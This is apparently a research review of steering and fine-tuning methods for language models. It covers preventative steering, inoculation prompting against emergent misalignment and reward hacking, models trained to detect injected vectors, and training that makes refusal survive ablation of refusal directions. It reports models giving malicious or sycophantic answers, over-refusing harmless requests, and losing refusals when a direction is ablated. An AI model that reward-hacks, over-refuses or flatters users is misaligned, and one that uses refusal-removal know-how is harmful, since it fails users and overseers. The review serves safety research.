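Researchers developed a form of intervention-aware training for concept-based classifiers before it was used with steering vectors. These classifiers first predict concepts that people can understand, such as the color of a bird's wing, and then use them to predict a label, such as the bird's species. If the classifier gets the wing color wrong, a user can correct it, and the species prediction should improve.

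Sometimes it gets worse. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) attributes this to training that gives the model no incentive to perform well under corrections. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) introduced a method that makes corrections during training. Each step starts with a random set of corrected concepts and adds a random number T of further corrections, which the method learns to choose so that they improve the prediction. The prediction loss combines the error before these T corrections with the error after them:

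L = (L_before + γᵀL_after) / (1 + γᵀ)

The superscript T is an exponent, and γ is at least 1, so more corrections give the corrected prediction more weight. With γ = 1.1 and five corrections, the corrected prediction gets about 62% of the weight.

The loss above rewards the right answer both with and without the intervention. Choosing the target output is easy for a classifier, because the bird's species doesn't change when a user corrects its wing color. Steering is supposed to change some answers, so the developer has to choose what the steered model should produce.

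KL-then-steer uses the original model's answers as the training target, which treats every effect of the vector as damage. A more precise target would be refusals for harmful requests and the original answers for ordinary ones. In the toy model, training does not counteract the vector if the target shift t equals the shift c that the hook adds, because the weights have no error to correct. The more precise target requires the developer to write or generate the desired answers, which makes steering less convenient.

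Stickland and colleagues also suggest reinforcement learning, with a reward model that wouldn't penalize helpful effects of steering. In their early experiments, a variant of reinforcement learning performed about as well as the KL loss but took ten times as long. Supervised training on the original model's written answers worked less well than either. Similarly, in quantization, matching probabilities worked better than training on written solutions.

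Training a model to ignore a vector on ordinary prompts suits a vector that should act only on unusual ones. It would suit a brevity vector badly, because users want brief answers to ordinary questions. For such behaviours, the developer needs a different training target.

**Range of vectors.** A model trained on a single vector can easily learn to cancel it, while training on many may leave less capacity for handling each one. Stickland and colleagues compared a narrow set of concepts, all of which had made the model more harmful in early tests, with a wider set. With steering off, the model trained on the narrow set scored 6.63 on MT-Bench, and the model trained on the wider set scored 6.49. That difference is small for a test of 80 questions, and it doesn't show which set better prepares a model for a new vector.

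**Strengths and unsteered batches.** A wide range of strengths prepares the model for strong steering but also gives it more reason to become insensitive. Unsteered batches counteract this. If a share u of the batches is unsteered, the toy model's best gain, the share of the vector's effect that later layers let through, becomes

g = X / (X + (1 − u)K)

where X is the natural variation along the vector and K is the average squared strength. With X = 1 and strengths between −3 and 3, K is 3:

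| Largest strength | Unsteered batches | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.57 |

In the toy model, leaving one batch in eight unsteered does little to preserve the vector's effect. Halving the maximum steering strength preserves the effect as much as leaving three quarters of the batches unsteered, but the model is then never trained under strong steering.

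In the real experiment, unsteered batches were instead meant to keep the model working well without steering. They raised its unsteered MT-Bench score from 6.44 to 6.63 with the narrow set of concepts and to 6.49 with the wide set. The authors suggest that without these batches, the model specializes too much in being steered.

Research on concept-based classifiers also supports limited exposure to interventions during training. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), randomly correcting concepts with a probability of 0.25 during training generally made the classifier respond better to later corrections on familiar data. The gain was smaller than for an earlier design, apparently because the newer classifier already responded well to corrections. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) fine-tunes an already trained network to respond to interventions but keeps the ordinary prediction loss,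 because training only for interventions could worsen normal predictions.

### Models that learn to report steering

A model that trains on injected vectors can also learn to detect them. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven chat models to detect whether a vector had been added to their activations and to name its concept. In half of the detection examples, they added a concept vector. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the one they had added. The rest were split evenly between random vectors and no vector. They also trained on an equal amount of ordinary instruction data, which helped preserve the models' other skills.

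The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts that it hadn't seen in training and named 71.2% of them correctly. It raised no false alarms, and before training it had detected only 7.9%. Results varied widely, and Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% after training. Some larger models can detect injected concepts without special training. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude models sometimes reported an injected concept before it had affected their written answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore treats the success of detection training as a sign that models already have more of this ability than they normally show.

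A model's report that it is being steered can be misleading, because steering can simply make the model more likely to answer "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to claim it had detected an injected thought, but also more likely to agree that humans can breathe underwater. Rivera and Africa's results are harder to explain this way, since their models also named the concepts. Gemma 2 9B also correctly rejected 94% of random vectors with the same length as the concept vectors.

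Gemma reliably detected vectors computed by other methods if they pointed in nearly the same direction as its training vectors. It missed almost all those with a cosine similarity below about 0.3, even at the same length. If tolerance generalizes the same way, a model could tolerate vectors similar to those in its training and still show side effects from others. The sycophancy result suggests that tolerance may extend further, but it covers only one new vector.

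Detecting a vector didn't help the models resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the targeted wrong answer more often after detection training. In Gemma, the rate rose from 14% to 40%. This is partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers made no sense, whereas the trained model stayed fluent and often gave the targeted answer. For someone who wants steering to work, this resembles tolerance, because steering did less damage to the trained model and had more of the intended effect.

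However, training lowered Gemma's score on a school mathematics test from 83% to 13%, though applying the trained LoRA at 90% of its strength raised the score to 33% without reducing detection. Training also raised Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%, even without steering.

KL-then-steer wouldn't necessarily produce models that report steering, because it trains the steered model to match the original model's answers. If the training prompts included a question about injected vectors, the original model would usually deny having one, and the steered model would learn to do the same. A developer who wants the model to disclose steering would have to include disclosure in the target answers.

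## Experiments that steer during fine-tuning and then stop

A model that learns from a steered teacher takes on the behaviour that the steering vector produces. Preventative steering also ends with an unsteered model, but the developer wants that model to show less of the behaviour.

The sign of the vector is easy to get wrong. A developer subtracts a flattery vector to make a finished chatbot less flattering, but adds the same vector during fine-tuning to stop a chatbot from learning flattery. Suppose the training data are support transcripts in which agents flatter customers while explaining a refund policy. With the vector added, the model already gives flattering words a high probability, so most of its remaining errors concern the refund policy, and training mainly corrects those. If the developer subtracted the vector instead, training would build extra flattery into the weights, as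 in the toy model.

Steering with the wrong sign during fine-tuning can make a model more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, also makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They found a direction in Qwen2.5 models that carries this behaviour. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 51% when Drake and Eberstadt steered away from this direction during fine-tuning.

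### The same method in words

Inoculation prompting uses a sentence in the prompt instead of a steering vector. The developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the prompts in the training data, leaves the answers unchanged, and drops the request after training. Anthropic's alignment blog describes preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a few months earlier, as a variant of inoculation prompting.

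Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training conversation began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish half included the instruction during training, the model reliably answered in French.

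Fine-tuning with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, on reward hacking, and on odd tastes such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow task. But the prompt had to describe the trait. For insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error worked, while a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention the error did not.

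A model can also learn what a prompt means from earlier training. Tan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that an assistant called Alice answers in capitals and one called Bob answers in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning. But according to Anthropic's blog, training for more epochs sometimes weakened the effect, and how strongly a prompt elicits a trait only roughly predicts how well it works as an inoculation.

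### Learning facts without learning to invent them

The clearest comparison between preventative and post-hoc steering comes from an experiment on teaching a model new facts. A model has difficulty distinguishing a new true fact from an invented one, because neither appeared in its earlier training. Fine-tuning on new facts could therefore teach the model those facts, or a general tendency to generate claims it hasn't learned.

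The researchers collected 1,000 facts about events after the training cutoff of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and turned each into 20 short conversations. After fine-tuning, they asked the model about each fact in new words. A judge model scored its answers to a separate set of questions for hallucination, from 0 to 100.

Before training, the model correctly answered 6% of the questions about the new facts because it could guess some events from earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93% but also made the model hallucinate more. The researchers then tried both kinds of steering at every layer, increasing the strength until hallucination returned to its original score of about 20. Post-hoc steering needed a strength of 2.0 and lowered accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Preventative steering needed 1.25 and left accuracy at 79%. Post-hoc steering therefore kept 36% of the 87-point gain from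 ordinary fine-tuning, while preventative steering kept 84%.

Post-hoc steering also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while preventative steering hardly changed them.

This comparison is fairer than most because both methods started from the same model and data and reached the same level of hallucination. A likely explanation for the gap is that a hallucination vector partly represents readiness to answer when unsure. Subtracting it from the finished model suppresses newly learned facts along with invented ones. Adding it during training supplies that readiness, so the weights can learn the facts without also learning to answer when unsure. Preventative steering still lost 14 points, so it did not fully separate the two, and the experiment covered only one model and one trait.

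### Steering on harmless data

Developers often don't know whether a dataset contains an unwanted trait, so they may want to steer as a precaution. The same researchers tested precautionary steering on two datasets that don't teach malice, sycophancy or hallucination, one of correct medical answers and one of answers the model had written itself.

Malice was already close to zero and stayed there. Sycophancy and hallucination started somewhat above zero, and preventative steering reduced both to about zero, with a negligible change in MMLU. The toy model predicts this reduction on neutral data.

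In a preliminary test, the researchers trained the model on the correct medical answers while steering with a malice vector at strength 3. The model scored 72.4% on MMLU before training, 68.8% after training without steering, and 72.3% after training with it. Its rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4% in both cases, so steering did not stop it from learning the medicine.

Steering during fine-tuning can still weaken harmless habits that appear in the same answers as the unwanted trait. Grant and colleagues trained a model on malicious answers written entirely in capitals, and steering with a malice vector at a strength of 2 cut the use of capitals from 99% to 51%. The higher strengths that nearly eliminated malice also prevented the use of capitals.

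### Vectors against prompts

A 2026 study compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting. For sycophancy, the researchers trained the model on problems in which the user proposes a correct greatest common divisor and the model agrees, then counted how often it agreed with wrong answers. For emergent misalignment, they trained on 6,000 trivia questions with obviously false answers and, separately, on about 1,000 examples of reward hacking. For languages, they trained on mathematics answers in an equal mix of two or three languages, at least one of which was unwanted.

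| Training data | Model | Trait after training | Effect of subtracting the vector in training | Inoculation prompt put back in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct answers | Gemma 2B | Less sycophancy with steering than with the prompt | More sycophancy | Less sycophancy in the steered model |
| False trivia answers | Qwen3-32B | No misalignment with either method (2.6% with neither) | No increase in misalignment | Less misalignment in the steered model |
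| Reward hacking | Mistral Small 24B | No misalignment with either method (1.4% with neither) | More misalignment | About the same in both |
| Mixed languages | Mistral Small 24B | Less of the unwanted language with steering | More of the subtracted language | Less of the unwanted language in the steered model |

Steering's advantage over inoculation prompting in reducing sycophancy depended on the vector. A vector computed from contrasting prompts that closely matched the task suppressed sycophancy almost completely, but one computed from more general prompts did worse than inoculation prompting.

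The fourth column covers subtracting a trait's vector during fine-tuning to increase the trait. Reversed prompts did not increase the trait. A model trained on a mix of languages with the instruction never to speak Spanish spoke less Spanish afterward, much as it would if the instruction had been to speak Spanish.

A likely reason is that the model ties what it learns to the prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026) found in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* that a fixed, arbitrary prompt during training can keep a learned trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. If Spanish answers appear in training only after an instruction about Spanish, the model may learn to give them only after that instruction, regardless of the instruction's content. When Riché and Warncke varied the wording of the inoculation prompt, both the wanted and unwanted traits appeared more often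 without the prompt.

Vectors can also be mixed in exact proportions. In the three-language test, one combined vector almost eliminated French and Spanish, so the model answered mostly in German. Adding the Spanish vector at full strength while subtracting a tenth of the German one suppressed Spanish and left French and German about equally common. Inoculation prompts that combined requests had much weaker effects and sometimes changed the mix of languages in the wrong direction.

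### What eight questions can show

The two tests of emergent misalignment provide little evidence about which method is better. Both used the same eight questions, and models trained with neither method gave misaligned answers only 2.6% and 1.4% of the time. A commenter objected that sampling more answers to each question doesn't add independent questions. If one question produced misaligned answers 11% of the time and the other seven never did, the average would be 1.4%. A method that prevented misaligned answers to that one question would then appear to prevent misalignment completely.

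These eight questions also produce unusually high rates of misaligned answers. Nadaf points out that the original study of emergent misalignment found a rate of 20% on them and only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

The objection matters less for the language tests, which used 100 held-out problems and found large differences. The researchers also compared steering with the best of six prompting set-ups, a comparison that favors prompting.

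Riché and colleagues made a broader comparison, with nine combinations of wanted and unwanted traits and models from five families. They measured emergent misalignment on the 48 questions. For preventative steering, they added a vector at one layer with a strength of 5, because it worked better than 1. On average, neither method beat the other at both suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. The uncertainty was large, and for emergent misalignment it may be larger than reported, because they treated 480 answers to the 48 questions as independent.

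Steering had a clearer advantage where a prompt could not elicit the trait. In one test, the training answers were in French, with the letters shifted as a cipher, and the model was meant to learn the French but not the cipher. The original model could not write the cipher on request. In another, the unwanted trait was hate speech, which the model refused to produce. Inoculation prompting failed in both tests and preventative steering succeeded, even though the researchers had to build its vectors from weak examples of each trait. Neither method prevented sycophancy in a third test, which used a model without instruction training.

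Their own method, the inoculation adapter, replaces the vector with a LoRA that they first train to produce the unwanted trait. They then freeze the LoRA, attach it during fine-tuning, and discard it afterward. The basic version suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than a vector or a prompt did, but it preserved wanted traits less well. A random LoRA of the same size had almost no effect, so disturbing the model during training isn't enough to suppress a trait.

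### Putting the prompt or the vector back

A trait can be missing from ordinary tests and still appear in particular contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with inoculation prompting became misaligned again when they were given the training prompt again. Harmless prompts of a similar form had the same effect, as did some with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the models had trained on their own answers or on answers that included reasoning.

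Diluting the harmful data, with no inoculation, left a similar problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when told in the system prompt to format its answers as a Python string.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studies which prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour. The most effective prompts produced activations similar to those under the inoculation prompt, and this similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording did.

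The test in the last column of the table favors preventative steering, which looks safer there, because only the inoculated models had trained with the prompt that the researchers put back. The equivalent test for a steered model is to add the vector again, and in the toy model doing so at the training strength restores the whole trait. When the researchers added the vector again after training on false trivia, the steered model showed little misalignment. However, the same vector had little effect on the original model or on the one trained without protection, so it was too weak to show whether the trait could return.

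In Grant and colleagues' experiments, random and unrelated vectors of equal length left at least 95% of the malice in place, so the trait isn't simply tied to the presence of any vector. A vector also has a practical advantage over an inoculation prompt, because a user can type something that resembles the prompt but can't add a vector to the activations. Some prompts might still move the activations close to their steered state, and the results on inoculation prompting are a reason to look for such prompts.

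### A safety audit

The fact-learning experiment and the tests on harmless data did not measure whether the models still refused harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, did so for three models. They fine-tuned each one on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination, adding the trait's vector at one layer with strengths from 0 to 3. The main safety measure was the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench test set that the model fulfilled:

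| Training data | Model | HarmBench success without steering (%) | HarmBench success at strength 3 (%) | Trait score at strength 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 | 11.9 | 27.9 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 14 | 59.8 |
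| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 48 | 76.4 |

Without steering, trait scores ranged from 89% to 100%. The hallucination vector therefore changed refusals far more than hallucination. Most of the fall in successful attacks had occurred by a strength of 1.25, where every model still scored above 96% for hallucination. MMLU changed by at most 2.1 points over any range of strengths, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the effect.

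Much of this effect may come from steering counteracting damage from the training data, as Tang and colleagues also suggest. Without steering, attacks succeeded far more often after training on hallucination data than after training on sycophancy data, so the hallucination data seem to have weakened refusals. Inventing an answer and complying with a harmful request both involve answering where the model would otherwise decline. If the hallucination vector supplies some of that tendency to answer during training, fine-tuning needs to change the weights less to produce it.

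They did not report attack success for the original models, so steering may have restored the models' original tendency to refuse or increased it beyond that level. They also did not test whether the steered models refused harmless requests. Excessive refusal could make a model look safer on HarmBench while making it less useful.

The improvement did not extend to every safety test. XSTest includes unsafe requests of a different kind, and at high strengths Qwen2.5-7B still complied with about 25–30% of them and Qwen2.5-14B with 37–43%.

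After sycophancy training, the two tests gave conflicting results. In Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench success rose while XSTest compliance fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench success stayed the same while XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so small changes are hard to interpret. For example, when Llama was trained on hallucination data, attack success fell to 14.5% at a strength of 2.25 and then rose to 22.0% at 3, a larger change than the rise after sycophancy training. The drops of 39 to 85 points after hallucination training occurred in all three models and are much too large to dismiss as noise.

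The audit doesn't show whether preventative steering works better than post-hoc steering, because Tang and colleagues tested post-hoc steering by subtracting the vectors from the original models. Those models had not been trained on the trait data and started with much lower trait scores, 4–34%. Post-hoc steering brought the scores below 6%. The text mostly stayed coherent, though the coherence score fell to 40% for hallucination in Llama. Tang and colleagues did not run the safety tests on these steered models.

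### Why hallucination was harder to suppress

In the fact-learning experiment, a strength of 1.25 returned hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B to about 20, while in the audit a strength of 3 left it at 77. The two strengths aren't directly comparable because the fact-learning experiment steered every layer, which adds to the stream repeatedly, while the audit steered only one.

The training data also differed. The new facts were true and encouraged hallucination only as a side effect, whereas Tang and colleagues trained on data chosen to teach it. In the toy model, when the data would cause a larger shift, preventing it requires a stronger vector.

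Steering a single layer works for some traits but not all. Grant and colleagues prevented most malice in Qwen2.5-7B that way, but at the same strength the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. In Qwen3-4B, a somewhat stronger hallucination vector lowered the score from 99.2 to 98.5, while inoculation prompting lowered it to 56.3. It was therefore possible to defend against the hallucination data, and a single direction at one layer may miss much of what the model learns from them.

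A higher strength might help, as it did for Riché and colleagues, but it would also risk blocking wanted behaviour. The audit gives another reason to doubt that the vector was just too weak. The same vectors greatly reduced successful attacks, so they strongly affected what the weights learned, but they had much less effect on hallucination. Training on the same data twice, once with one layer steered and once with all of them, would show how much the choice of layers matters.

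## Experiments that remove a direction during training

Preventative steering keeps a model from learning a trait. A developer can also use a training-time hook to protect a behaviour the model already has. The hook removes a direction that the behaviour relies on. The developer trains the model to behave the same way without that direction, then turns the hook off. If the training works, the model can keep the behaviour even if someone later removes the direction again.

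The experiments tested refusal, which can depend heavily on a few directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal share a large common component.

These experiments aim to make the model compensate for the removed direction. The desired output is a refusal whether the hook is on or off, so the model can lower its loss only by learning another way to refuse. When Bhalla and colleagues steered a model towards refusal, by contrast, it learned to bypass the vector, which defeated the purpose of the method. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Riché and colleagues used as a baseline, has the opposite aim to these experiments, since it ablates unwanted concepts during fine-tuning to keep the model from learning to rely on them.

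### Refusal feature adversarial training

An early version of the method comes from Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. It works as follows:

1. Every four training steps, compute a refusal direction at each layer, using the difference of means between 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.
2. On harmful requests, ablate these directions with probability 0.5 in about the last three quarters of the layers, and train the model to refuse either way.
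3. On harmless requests, leave the hook off and train the model to give helpful answers.

They trained a LoRA on three models for one epoch, with 5,000 requests of each kind and 150 harmless requests that look dangerous. They then ablated the refusal direction in the finished models and measured how often harmful requests got a harmful answer. The comparison model had the same refusal training without the hook:

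| Model | Harmful answers, original (%) | Trained without the hook (%) | Trained with the hook (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

The hook accounts for most of the improvement in Llama and Mistral, but ordinary refusal training accounts for about two thirds of it in Gemma. The models also resisted jailbreak prompts better when the hook was not in use. The average success rate across four kinds of jailbreak fell from 17% to 8% in Llama, from 71% to 18% in Mistral and from 35% to 9% in Gemma.

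The reported side effects were small. MMLU changed by less than a point, and MT-Bench fell by at most 0.26. On harmless XSTest requests that resemble harmful ones, compliance stayed about the same in Llama and Gemma and fell from 92.4% to 88.4% in Mistral, where training without the hook had the same effect. But the 150 extra training examples also came from XSTest, so this test may underestimate over-refusal on other prompts.

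A later replication found a much larger side effect. In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) adapted the method to Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model. After training, the model refused 23.8% of harmless prompts, up from 7.8% before.

A separate, shorter experiment tested fine-tuning with each of two components, with both, and with neither. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model refused 15.6% of harmless prompts, and adding ablation raised this to 27.2%. Also training the model to match the original's next-token probabilities at the end of each prompt reduced these refusals to 1.6%, but left its MMLU score 3.7 points below the original's. Neither component alone lowered MMLU by more than half a point. Each combination was run only once, for eight training steps, so it's unclear whether the MMLU drop would recur.

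Coalson and Hong (2026) left refusal feature adversarial training out of their comparisons in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results.

### Removing the direction at random

DeepRefusal, from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), computes a single refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed. During training, it removes this direction at randomly selected layers and tokens. It selects each layer with probability p, then each token with probability p, so at p = 0.5 it removes the direction at about a quarter of all layer-token combinations. Some training examples also contain the start of a harmful answer, after which the model has to return to refusing.

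They trained four models for one epoch with a LoRA. The table shows harmful answers after ablating a refusal direction computed from the model being tested, and refusals of 200 harmless but suspicious-looking requests. The models trained without the hook used the same data, including the harmful openings:

| Model | Harmful answers, original (%) | Without the hook (%) | With the hook (%) | Harmless refusals without the hook (%) | With the hook (%) |
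|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.5 | 77.7 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 29.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.4 | 80.6 | 36.9 | 43.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 78.9 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 36.0 | 8.5 |

The hook greatly improved robustness in all three models with robustness results, though Llama-2 remained fairly vulnerable. Over-refusal increased in two models and fell sharply in the other two.

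MMLU scores stayed within a point of the original in every model, but MT-Bench scores fell by 0.4 to 1.0 points. Most of that drop seems to come from the training data, since the models trained without the hook lost 0.5 to 1.2 points. Only Llama-3 scored lower with the hook than without it (5.94 against 6.28).

Coalson and Hong retested the method with their own prompts and directions, and the robustness ranking of the two Llama models reversed. Llama-3 gave harmful answers in 27% of cases, averaged over two ways of finding the direction, and Llama-2 in 2%. Robustness on one set of prompts and one estimate of the direction therefore poorly predicts robustness on another. They also found more over-refusal in newer models. In Gemma-2-2B, compliance with harmless XSTest requests fell from 98% to 34%, although the model still answered 90% of ordinary requests.

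### Choosing how often to remove it

Xie and colleagues varied p on Llama-3-8B:

| p | Points where the hook acts | Harmful answers, original direction removed (%) | Harmful answers, new direction removed (%) | Harmless refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
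| 1 | 100% | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

The "new direction" was computed from the model after training. At p = 0.3, removing the original refusal direction left most refusals intact, but removing the new direction still disabled most of them. Training had apparently moved refusal from one direction to another without making it much less concentrated. A developer who tested only the original direction would have thought the training had worked.

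The toy model suggests why a small p trains the model too little and a large p makes it refuse too much. Let θ be the strength of refusal along the direction that the hook removes, and φ its strength along another route. A reliable refusal needs a total of 1, and the model starts with θ = 1 and φ = 0. If the hook is on for a share p of the training, the loss is

L = (p/2)(φ − 1)² + ((1 − p)/2)(θ + φ − 1)²

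At the start, the second term is zero because the model already refuses when the hook is off. Only the first term pushes φ up, with a force proportional to p, so a small p builds the second route slowly. At p = 1, θ stays at 1 while φ grows towards 1, as in the earlier ablation example, so lifting the hook gives a total close to 2. After 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, the results are:

| p | Refusal strength with the direction removed (φ) | Refusal strength with the hook lifted (θ + φ) |
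|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.88 |

A total well above 1 would make the model refuse borderline requests that it should answer. This matches Llama-3, where robustness and over-refusal both rise with p. Ablation may also cause over-refusal by hiding one of the model's best signals that a request is harmful. If the model has to refuse without that signal, it may learn to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

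The toy model also predicts that for any p between 0 and 1, the excess eventually disappears, because θ shrinks as φ takes over. The evidence for this is weak. When Merchan and colleagues trained for three epochs instead of one, harmless refusals fell only from 23.8% to 21.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Fixed, recomputed and accumulated directions

Xie and colleagues found that removing a fixed direction throughout training worked better on Llama-3-8B than recomputing the direction, even though a fixed direction can go out of date as the model finds new ways to refuse. After training with the fixed direction removed, ablation led to harmful answers in 0.2% of cases. The figure was 75.8% with a recomputed direction and 77.4% with a separate direction for each layer, both about as bad as training with no hook.

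They explain that the recomputed direction was unstable. A good refusal direction should make the model refuse when added and stop it from refusing when removed, and the recomputed ones often failed these checks. If the hook removes something other than refusal, training does not push the model to develop a second way to refuse.

This conflicts with the results of Yu and colleagues, who recomputed a separate direction for every layer and still cut harmful answers in the same model from 53% to 10%. Their hook removed the directions at all the chosen layers together, while the other method sampled layers and tokens independently. This difference might matter because a direction removed at only a few points can remain elsewhere in the network, particularly if each layer has a slightly different one. No experiment varied only this feature, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain.

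Recomputing the direction also lets the model go back to using the old one once the hook moves to a new one, and better estimates wouldn't fix this. Coalson and Hong prevent it by keeping every earlier direction ablated. In each of ten rounds, they find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, add it to the list of ablated directions, and train the model to refuse with the whole list ablated. On harmless requests, they turn the hook off and train the model to match the original model's probabilities.

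A comparison version ablated only the latest direction in each round. Both versions of Llama-3-8B learned several directions that could each trigger refusals. After all ten directions found in each model were removed, the model trained with the full list ablated gave harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests, and the other did so for 97%. A model with several refusal directions may therefore still need them together to refuse.

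The 1% figure applies only to directions that were removed during training. When the authors found a new direction in the finished model and removed it, harmful answers rose to 17%, still far below the original model's 93%. Only the first five of the ten directions were noticeably active on harmful requests, and the authors suspect that later rounds produced nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions can't detect.

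This method had smaller side effects than DeepRefusal in the paper's tests. In Llama-3-8B, compliance with harmless XSTest requests fell from 98% to 92%, compared with 70% for DeepRefusal. Its MT-Bench score fell from 6.4 to 6.1, and accuracy on six general tests hardly changed. Results were worse in Llama-2-7B, where XSTest compliance fell from 72% to 46%.

The model needed training on harmless requests to keep answering them. Gemma-2-2B complied with only 41% of harmless requests when the loss on them had no weight, and with 94.5% when it had twice the normal weight. The same change raised the rate of harmful answers under jailbreak prompts only from 0.1% to 1.8%. A developer can therefore limit over-refusal by giving this loss more weight, without ablating less often.

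### How training changes the geometry of refusal

Latent adversarial training also disturbs activations during training, but it doesn't choose a refusal direction in advance. At each step, it searches for the small push δ that raises the loss most, then updates the weights to lower the loss despite that push:

min over weights, max over δ, of L(g(h + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here h is the activation at one layer, g is the rest of the network, y is the correct answer, and ε limits the size of the push δ. Since δ can point anywhere, one might expect this training to spread refusal over many directions.

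Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, expected this too, but found the reverse in Llama-2-7B. They took the differences between activations on harmful and harmless requests and measured how much of the variation lay along the two largest components. The share was 54% in the original chat model, 74% after latent adversarial training at layer 4, and 49% in a third model trained with similar pushes to its input embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before the first layer).

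With each model's own refusal direction ablated, the original model refused 20.4% of harmful requests, the model with latent adversarial training refused 16.9%, and the embedding-trained model refused 38.1%. The difference between the first two could be due to chance, but the embedding-trained model was clearly more robust. When the original model's direction was ablated instead, the model with latent adversarial training refused 25.8%, slightly more than the original model. As with DeepRefusal at p = 0.3, testing with the original model's direction made the trained model look more robust than it was.

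The wording of refusals may also affect how concentrated they are. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, starts from the loss on the first token of a refusal. If that token is r, the gradient at the last layer is

Wp − w_r

where w_r is the vector that the model uses to score r, and Wp is the average of these vectors over all tokens, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. When every refusal in the training data begins with "I'm sorry", every example contributes the same −w_r, and training pushes the activations in similar directions.

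Labunets measures the spread with the stable rank, which is the total squared size of a set of changes divided by the part along its largest direction. If three perpendicular directions account for 8, 1 and 1 units, the stable rank is 10/8 = 1.25, and if they account for 4, 3 and 3, it is 10/4 = 2.5. For first tokens, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1 when there is only one first token and 4 when four are equally common.

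Labunets fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings, and compared them at checkpoints where each model refused about 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, refusal spread over more directions, and removing a single direction reduced refusals less.

This approach needs no hook, so a developer could combine it with ablation during training. But the evidence comes from one small model. Labunets didn't test removing several directions at once and doubts that varied openings would be a complete defence.

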